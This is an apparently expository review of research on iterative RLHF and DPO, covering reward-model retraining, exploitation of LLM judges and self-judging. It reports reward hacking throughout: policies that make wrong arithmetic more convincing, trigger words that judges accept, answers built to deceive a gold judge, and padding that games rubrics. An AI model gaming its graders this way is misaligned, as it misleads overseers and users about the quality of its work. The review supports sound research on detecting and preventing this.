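Gauthier and colleagues describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, leads by producing answers. The reward model, with parameters φ, follows by fitting the labels on those answers, which gives it new parameters φ*(θ). If J is the usual RLHF objective, a policy that takes this response into account maximises:

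F(θ) = J( θ, φ*(θ) )

Changing θ affects F in two ways, and the chain rule separates them:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which the paper calls the parameter-steering term, measures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model and how that in turn alters the policy's rewards. PPO and similar algorithms leave it out. This can lead to what the paper calls *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and retraining on its answers reinforces them.

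Including the second term is equivalent to training on a different reward:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ⟨ g , I(x, y) ⟩

Here r(x, y) is the retrained reward model's score. The influence I(x, y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if the answer had slightly more weight in training. The vector g is the direction that would most increase the average score of the policy's answers. The inner product of I(x, y) and g is positive if training on the answer would make the next reward model score the policy's answers higher on average.

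The exact term rewards high scores from the next reward model, whether or not the answers deserve them, so the paper's claim that the term is self-correcting is less secure than it sounds. An accurate label on an overrated answer does lower that answer's score. But if the same update raises the scores of the policy's other answers, the formula gives the overrated answer a bonus.

### A penalty for overrated answers

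The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the missing term back to the reward. The exact version is too expensive for a large model, so they simplify it to each answer's effect on its own score. When the reward model learns from numerical ratings, the correction becomes:

correction = −( r(x, y) − U(x, y) ) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

U is the answer's true quality, and the last factor measures how easily training changes the answer's score. The simplified version avoids the problem with generosity because it always penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones.

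Suppose a flattering answer scores 4 but deserves 2, and a plain one scores 3 but deserves 4. If the last factor is 1 for both and the correction has a weight of 0.5, their adjusted rewards are 3 and 3.5, so the plain answer ranks higher. In the earlier example, the reward model underrates an explanation with slightly less detail than y = 4, and the bonus pulls the policy back towards the ideal.

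U is unknown in practice, and a developer who knew it could train on it directly. The researchers therefore also propose a lookahead version, which estimates the error from the reward model's last two checkpoints. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated.

They first tested the version that uses U on a small artificial problem. The policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and true quality had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent points. Over 4,000 iterations, the standard policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the FPO policy reached it.

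### The test on Llama

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer, with or without the FPO correction. They used that answer to update only the final layer of the reward model, then fine-tuned the policy on it. This procedure is neither PPO nor DPO. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the finished policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

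| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is statistically strong, but the comparison is uneven. That version of FPO used true preferences for all eight candidates to choose among them, while the standard method received true preferences only for the answer it had already chosen. The lookahead version had no such advantage, and its lead was much smaller. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), with only one training run per method.

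The definition of "true preference" is a bigger problem. A frozen copy of the starting model rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the words. The correction therefore favoured answers the starting model was likely to write, and some of the benefit may have come from keeping the policy close to that model, as a stronger KL penalty would. The evaluation also left out the starting model, so we cannot tell whether standard training made the policy worse. The correction changed which answers the policy learned from, and the judge preferred the outcome, but the results do not show that alignment collapse occurred.

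Some evidence suggests that the lookahead estimate works as intended. In 93% of cases, it agreed with the true preferences about whether the reward model was overconfident, and it changed the chosen answer in 224 of the 500 iterations. Neither version noticeably reduced general knowledge scores. But FPO with true preferences was sometimes too cautious. When asked which common vaccines permanently alter DNA, it declined to answer, while the standard and lookahead policies correctly replied that none do.

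### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduces over-optimisation, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that it can entrench errors. Several differences between their experiments could explain the disagreement.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, artificial problem | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy training | PPO | Gradient steps on the reward | Fine-tuning on the best of 8 |
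| Source of labels | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Exact true quality | Frozen copy of the starting model |
| What learns in the reward model | Whole network | Whole network | Final layer |
| Data for each update | 1,000 to 4,000 pairs | Last 50 points | Newest 4 pairs |
| Restarts | Reward model always, policy in the best version | None | None |

Label errors do not explain these results. On the artificial problem, the policy missed the peak even though the labels were exactly right. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and measured success, so the labels were also right by that standard. Human labellers often make mistakes, and neither experiment tests the effect of such mistakes, so both may overstate the benefits of retraining.

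The reward model's capacity matters. When Gauthier and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units, collapse largely disappeared even without FPO. Wolf and colleagues also got better results from their larger reward models, but even those were less than a fortieth of the gold model's size, and retraining still helped. A reward model evidently doesn't have to be as complex as the labeller, as long as it can represent the labeller's preferences among the answers the policy might write.

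Both studies favour keeping all the old data. On the artificial problem, the standard policy came close to the peak when the small reward model trained on its full history. Keeping only the latest 500 points did not reliably help, perhaps because they covered just the last 100 of 4,000 iterations, by which time the policy had already drifted. The early answers in that problem seem to have been useful because they came from a different region from the later ones, while in Wolf and colleagues' experiment the number of labels seems to have mattered more.

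Restarting the policy accounts for much of the remaining difference. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy, as Gauthier and colleagues did, it failed to recover despite new labels and a new reward model. On the artificial problem, however, either using a larger reward model or keeping all the old data was enough without restarts, so restarting may not always be necessary. The evidence so far suggests that retraining works when the reward model is large enough and is trained on old data as well as new, and that restarting the policy adds further protection. Varying all three factors on one language model would be a better test.

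### What carries over to DPO

The advice about data should apply to iterative DPO, because the reward model learns from labelled pairs in the same way whichever algorithm trains the policy. The feedback loop also occurs in iterative DPO, since it arises whenever the scorer learns from answers the policy wrote.

The advice about restarts is less certain. Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's weights in iterative DPO and saw no loss of quality, but they ran only three rounds and kept the reference model fixed. Wolf and colleagues' weakly restrained policies probably moved much further. Iterative DPO with a moving reference is closer to Wolf and colleagues' failing version, because drift accumulates across rounds.

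FPO could also work with DPO. In the Llama experiment, it only changed which of eight answers the policy learned from. A developer could use the same adjusted score to pick winners and losers for preference pairs. DPO ignores the size of the score difference, so the correction would matter only when it changed which answers scored highest or lowest. No one in either study tried this.

### Retraining without new human labels

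*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on DPO by retraining the reward model without new human labels. The method starts with an ordinary round of iterative DPO. The old and new policies then answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to prefer the new policy's answers, on the assumption that training has improved them.

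A filter removes the least plausible pairs. With a threshold of 1 point, it keeps a pair if the current reward model gives the new answer 3.0 and the old one 1.0. It also keeps the pair if the new answer scores 1.8 and the old one 2.0, because the disagreement is small, but removes it if the new answer scores 0.5 and the old one 2.0.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 23.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Ordinary iterative DPO raised this to 47.2% in three rounds. Their method reached 54.1% in two rounds, even though it set aside a third of the prompts for the reward model. On Arena-Hard, it scored 38.4, compared with 34.7 for iterative DPO.

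The reward model appears to have improved as well. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* reports that the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. All of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while the average of the other three categories did not change. Stronger evidence comes from training a different policy, Mistral-7B, which reached a win rate of 46.8% with the updated reward model and 42.0% with the original. This suggests that the reward model did more than learn to give the first policy's outputs higher scores.

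Still, the method has no reliable way to detect reward hacking. If the policy earns higher scores by exploiting the reward model, its new answers contain the exploit, and the next update trains the reward model to prefer them even more strongly. The filter and the check that selects the best policy checkpoint both use scores from that same reward model, so they let the exploit through. Accurate labels would expose the error when the policy sampled an overrated answer, but this method trains on the answer in a way that reinforces the error.

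Two of the method's design choices limit this danger. The reward model trains on a mixture of the new comparisons and pairs labelled by the original reward model, which worked better than either alone. For a second full cycle, the researchers restarted both models from their original versions and used the trained ones only to generate data. Both models improved further, but they warn that over-optimisation may occur if the process continues indefinitely.

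Other recent systems update the scorer more selectively. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model to grade the evidence a policy extracts from long documents, and fine-tunes the reward model only on attempts that pass a check for consistent outcomes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead updates the model that writes the grading criteria. It switches from training the policy to improving the criteria when rewards stay saturated, meaning they no longer separate good answers from bad, and switches back when the criteria stop improving.

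For mathematics, known solutions can replace human labels. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) train the policy with GRPO and update the reward model at every step. A rule-based checker finds one of the policy's responses that matches the known solution, and another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original response above the rewritten one.

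The checker is useful for updating the reward model, even though it is too strict to grade every answer. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. It rejected many of the others because they used an unexpected format. The reward model can recognise those too. Hong and colleagues report that updating the reward model reduced reward hacking but improved the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by only 0.54%.

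Unlike the comparisons in Mutual-Taught, these labels contain information from outside the two models. But the wrong answers come from the rewriting model, not the policy, so if the policy starts producing an unusual kind of wrong answer that the reward model accepts, the next update may include no similar examples.

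## Answers that convince a judge without being correct

Some wrong answers look right. Suppose a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before. A model might add 20% of $80, which is $16, and answer $96. The steps are easy to follow, but the discount was 20% of the original price, which was $100. An LLM judge with no answer key has to notice the error. If it accepts $96, DPO may train the policy to write more answers like it.

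Judge exploitation is reward hacking in which the scorer is an LLM judge. A judge's errors matter more when the policy can learn to cause them.

### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. A judge that accepts one wrong answer in five, whatever the answer looks like, makes random errors. An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors, for example by using that word.

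The researchers trained two small models on arithmetic with reinforcement learning and added errors to an otherwise exact checker. Moderate random errors mostly slowed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format also mostly slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format.

A judge that accepted every answer containing a chosen word did lasting damage. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code with invented output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under the exact checker. Training could collapse in this way even if the judge accepted very few wrong answers at the start. The outcome depended on how often the starting policy used the word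 and how much extra reward the word earned.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and likewise concluded that a judge's error rate matters less than whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. They also found that LLM judges tend to accept answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

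Regrading the same answers can help separate noise from bias. In one of 16 runs in Su's *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a policy exploited a GPT-4o judge, even though the judge could see the reference answer. The judge marked 31.3% of the policy's answers to a set of factual questions correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. In five repeat gradings, the judge marked between 32% and 34% correct. The policy had adopted a formatting style that the judge consistently favoured, so averaging several gradings, as Yuan and colleagues did, would not have removed the bias.

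In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They multiplied how often the policy produced each kind of flawed answer by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose one kind appears in 1 answer per 1,000 and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, while another appears in 5 per 1,000 and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. In 10,000 answers, the first earns 9 undeserved rewards and the second earns 30, so training should reinforce the second sooner.

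This product identified the first flaw exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6. The researchers had to fine-tune their small policy to give the flawed answers, because it almost never did so naturally. The experiment therefore shows which flaw is exploited first more clearly than how often exploitation would happen in practice.

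Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy rarely solved. The researchers used GRPO, which weights an accepted answer in a group of eight at about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but at only 0.5 if six are. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore influences training most when the group contains few correct answers.

A more accurate judge did not offer more protection either. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy on a fixed test in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the degenerate answers the policy had learned to produce.

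### Training a model on its own verdicts

Those experiments used reinforcement learning, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used DPO in a loop much like self-rewarding training. The work is a single-author preprint, and its main experiment prevents the policy from reasoning at length, so its numbers warrant some caution.

Zhou trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then graded the answers from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct solution, and accepted those that scored at least 0.5. DPO trained the policy on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. The main experiment had two rounds and three random seeds.

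Meanwhile, a program checked the policy's final answers on separate test questions against the known solutions. These results never entered the judge's prompt or the training data. If the judge's pass rate rose but accuracy on the test questions did not, the judge was overrating the policy.

The policy ran with its reasoning mode switched off and had to return only a final answer and a trace of its working. Zhou chose this setup to keep accuracy low and leave plenty of wrong answers for training to act on. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on the full test set of 1,319 questions. The first two rows average the results of the trained models from all three seeds, and the last two come from one seed.

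| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy on the hidden check | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Share of correct answers accepted | 0.964 | 0.965 |

The pass rate combines the correct answers that the judge accepts with the wrong ones it accepts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong ones. So:

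pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

With the figures from before training, this gives:

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

Before training, 28% of the answers the judge accepted were correct, compared with 21% of all answers. After training, the figures were about 21% and 20%, so the judge's approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

Most of the final gap of 0.74 between pass rate and accuracy existed before training. The judge already accepted many of the untrained model's wrong answers, which produced a gap of 0.51, and DPO added another 0.23.

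To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the policy had learned to make its errors more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training, which rules out the usual bias towards length as the explanation. They were neatly structured but contained faulty arithmetic.

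In a control experiment, Zhou chose the DPO pairs by exact match with the correct answer and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. With the judge's labels, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The judge's labels therefore caused the inflation, not DPO itself. But even perfect labels improved this policy's accuracy only slightly, so its flat accuracy with the judge's labels is weaker evidence against the judge than it first appears.

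The effect also varied between runs. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds, again without a gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A Llama model showed a weaker effect, probably because its judge was strict and initially accepted only 13% of its wrong answers. A developer who runs such a loop once and sees no exploitation could have been lucky.

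### How large the gap can become

Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the pass-rate formula gives:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, which makes FPR and TPR both equal to 1. Therefore:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

Zhou presents this as a falsifiable bound, but it must hold if accuracy and pass rate are measured at the same time, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. It becomes a prediction when developers use the accuracy from before training, because training might lower accuracy and make the gap larger than expected. Measuring how close the gap comes to the limit is more informative.

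| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| 4B model, chain of thought | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

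When the policy could write out a chain of thought, the gap shrank to less than 9 points. The judge still accepted over half of the wrong answers, but only about one answer in six was wrong. On TruthfulQA, the judge was slightly too harsh, and Zhou found no sign of exploitation. A small gap can therefore mean either that the judge is good or that the policy makes few errors. The chain-of-thought result comes from a single seed.

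Current models have little trouble with grade-school mathematics when they can reason, so the 0.74 gap is a poor guide to how they would do on it in ordinary use. The concern is with harder tasks. With normal reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B solved 30% of recent programming problems, but the share of its own programs that it judged to pass was 27.5 points higher than the share that passed the hidden tests.

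Zhou did not train on the programming problems, but did test having the judge pick the best of several programs. By this experiment's way of counting, the gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 59 points when the judge chose from 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. So the problem does not depend on suppressing reasoning, although there is less evidence on what DPO would do in this setting.

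### Other judges and panels of judges

A different judge might notice errors that the policy's own judge misses. To test this, Zhou used models that had taken no part in the training to grade the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after it. In the table, discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so a judge that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones scores zero.

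| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

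Every judge, including models from other developers, accepted wrong answers more often after training, so a model's preference for its own writing cannot explain the increase. About half of the fall in Llama's discrimination came from rejecting more correct answers. Its acceptance of correct answers fell by 10 points, from 75% to 65%, while its acceptance of wrong ones rose by 9.

Requiring all three judges to agree hardly helped. The panel accepted almost as many wrong answers as Llama, the strictest judge, did alone. The table shows the seed with the mildest result. Across all three seeds, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

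Using several judges, like using an ensemble of reward models, helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But because convincing answers tend to fool them all, they do so 36.5% of the time. If training then makes every wrong answer look convincing, the rate rises to 73%.

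Zhou proves a more general version of this. Suppose every judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as it looks more plausible. Then a panel of those judges does too, provided that one more vote to accept never changes the panel's decision from accept to reject. Majority voting and unanimity both meet this condition. Changing the number of votes needed makes the panel stricter or more lenient, but it can't separate correct answers from wrong ones that look just as good.

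Other evidence suggests that LLM judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items; if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, even when they agreed unanimously. These figures come from fixed sets of answers. Training against a panel can make shared errors more frequent, because the model can learn to produce more of the answers that the judges misjudge together.

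Zhou tested this by using the three-judge panel as the scorer for DPO. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Training with Llama as the only judge also failed, leaving a gap of 0.40. Gupta and Joshi discuss methods of combining verdicts that account for errors the judges share, but the studies they cite had not tested those methods in reinforcement learning.

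### A judge that answers first

A judge might do better if it solved the problem itself. Zhou first tried telling the judge to do this and to reject any answer it was unsure about, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The judge seems to have used the answer it had already read as a starting point for its own.

The next version of the judge had to write down its own answer first, then accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. In the jacket example, the judge would work out $100, compare it with $96 and reject. The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, or from more than 60 to about one across 128 questions, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. A Llama judge also improved, accepting 3.5% of wrong answers.

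There is a simple reason why this can work. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy. So:

FPR ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems by itself, which limits its false-positive rate to about 7%. The earlier judge's false-positive rate was 71.9%, far above this limit, which suggests that the policy's answers influenced that judge.

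Hiding the policy's answer until the judge has finished enforces this independence more strictly. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used it to choose the DPO pairs, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers during training. It also prevented exploitation in three runs with the Gemma policy.

These results probably overstate how much the order of steps helps. The commit-first version also replaces the judge's own score with a test of whether two answers match. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

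The remedy also relied on an unusually strong judge. In the main experiment, the same 4-billion-parameter model solved 21% of problems as the policy and 93% as the judge, because only the judge could reason before answering. A developer would normally let the policy reason too, and the judge would then also struggle with the problems the policy still found hard. The two might make the same mistakes, which would weaken the protection.

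In the programming experiment, making the 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first reduced its gap from 38 to 23 points when it chose from 16 programs. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse after writing a solution, with its gap rising from 59 to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. A weak judge may also reject a correct answer because it failed to find that answer itself.

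Even where the remedy worked, it kept training from rewarding convincing errors but did not make the policy noticeably more accurate. It also needs answers that the judge can match exactly. Two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common, and Zhou leaves such tasks to future work.

### Judges for open-ended requests

Answers to open-ended requests usually can't be checked exactly, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, as a gold judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies with GRPO, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers.

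Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, reasoned first. With judges that scored immediately, the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from the gold judge fell sharply. This is the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. It happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though with larger judges the gold scores peaked higher and fell later. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

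The 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed much better. The policies' gold scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy with very high scores was writing answers that misled the gold judge instead of doing what users had asked. The pattern appeared consistently in more than 100 answers they inspected.

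The deception also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time. That put the policy above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them, also through deceptive outputs. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the deception did not stop it.

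A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement, did not predict any of this.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate scores | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, immediate scores, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High, through deception |
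| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

One possible explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge also inherits its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the smaller judge often fools the larger one too. If so, the high gold scores partly measure how similar the two judges are. The other two starting policies scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the most striking result depends on the policy as well as the judge.

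The experiment also shows a weakness in using a strong model as the gold standard. A gap between the training judge's scores and the gold judge's reveals exploitation only if the same answers don't also fool the gold judge. In this experiment, the scores suggested success, and the problem became clear only when someone read the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which measures reward hacking by comparing a training judge with a stronger one, likewise notes that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

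### Grading with a list of criteria

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each prompt, so that it doesn't have to decide what a good answer is. But the judge may still have biases that a policy can exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave rubric-based judges known biases, which let them reproduce reward hacking and identify when it began.

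*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026; Scale AI, ICML) separates errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. A panel of three frontier models then checked the results. Of the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the training judge, the researchers measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

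With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so more and more of the apparent progress was false. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Judges made many errors by accepting part of what a criterion required. For example, if a criterion says that the answer should tell a patient to stop a medicine and call a doctor, a careless judge may give full credit to an answer that only mentions the doctor. Judges also credited claims that an answer had only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of error was nearly the same.

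The second problem persisted with a better judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. Only the instructions changed, so a difference in judges can't explain the reversal.

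On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.9 lower for factual correctness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include and only 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts a good medical answer needs than every way it could mislead someone. So the model could gain rubric points by adding material, even when some of it was wrong or unnecessary.

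The researchers ran each configuration only once, and the panel consisted of language models, which may share the training judges' weaknesses. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as much as people agree with each other, so the evidence about misapplied criteria is stronger than the evidence that overall quality declined.

### Whether the findings apply to DPO

Liu's and Mahmoud's teams trained their policies with GRPO, so their results don't automatically apply to iterative DPO. But the basic danger still applies, because DPO learns from whichever answer the judge prefers, and Zhou observed exploitation with DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that online DPO and GRPO gave similar results on open-ended requests when both used fresh answers.

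Hard problems may be as risky for DPO as they are for GRPO, but for a different reason. When the judge can only accept or reject answers, a problem yields no pair if the judge rejects them all. If the judge mistakenly accepts one wrong answer and rejects the rest, that answer becomes the winner of a pair. On problems the policy can't solve, every winner will be a wrong answer that the judge accepted.

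Rare exploits may spread less easily, because iterative DPO generates new answers in only a few rounds. Suppose a deceptive answer appears once in 10,000 samples and always wins. A round with 20,000 prompts and eight answers each, as in Dong and colleagues' recipe, would produce about 16 of them among up to 20,000 training pairs. The updated policy wouldn't generate new answers until the next round. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, a flaw took hold only after it had been rewarded 234 to 804 times, and the policy produced it increasingly often along the way. Those figures apply to GRPO on small models, but they suggest that two or three rounds of DPO could end before a rare exploit spreads.

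Liu and colleagues' main experiments had no KL penalty, so DPO's reference model might also slow exploitation, though adding a penalty did not stop their policies from exploiting the judge. Few rounds and a fixed reference model would not have prevented Zhou's result either, because the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers from the beginning. A policy needs little exploration to exploit a flaw that common, and Zhou's did so within two rounds.

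## What a model can learn from its own judgments

A self-judge runs on the same weights as the policy it grades, so any knowledge it uses is already in the policy. Yet Yuan and colleagues' models gave better answers after training on their own grades. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that this seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, which implies that self-training cannot create information the model does not already contain. One possible explanation is that models often fail to use knowledge they have when they write, and training on their own judgments could bring more of it into their answers.

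### When checking is easier than answering

Suppose a user asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Checking a pair takes one multiplication, which is less work than searching for the answer, 89 and 97. A model may therefore answer with a wrong pair but detect the error when it multiplies the numbers. Its judgment then contains information that the answer lacked, because it comes from a calculation the model skipped when answering.

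Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this is worth. Their *generation-verification gap* is the improvement in average quality when a model keeps only the answers it rates highly:

gap = quality of the answers the judge keeps − quality of all answers

If a model writes ten answers to a question and four are right, its accuracy is 40%. If its judge keeps five of them and three of those are right, accuracy among the kept answers is 60% and the gap is 20 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here the 60 points between 40% and 100%, which gives one third.

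When a judge accepts or rejects each answer, its gap on a question is positive if it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. In Zhou's main experiment, DPO removed nearly all of the judge's already small gap.

Training helps only if the gap is positive, the policy's answers to a question vary in quality, and the updated model reproduces the answers that the judge kept.

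Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and graded every answer once. The researchers tried several grading methods, including a right-or-wrong verdict, a score with an explanation, and a knockout tournament between answers.

On mathematics problems, medium and large models usually had a positive gap when they explained their grades. Small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B mostly did not, although they solved some of the problems. Accuracy gains across four Qwen-2 models were modest. Single grading methods added 0.2 to 5.3 points, and keeping only answers that passed two methods raised the largest gain to 7.7 points. When models explained their grades, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining.

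The results were quite different for trivia questions and for small sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

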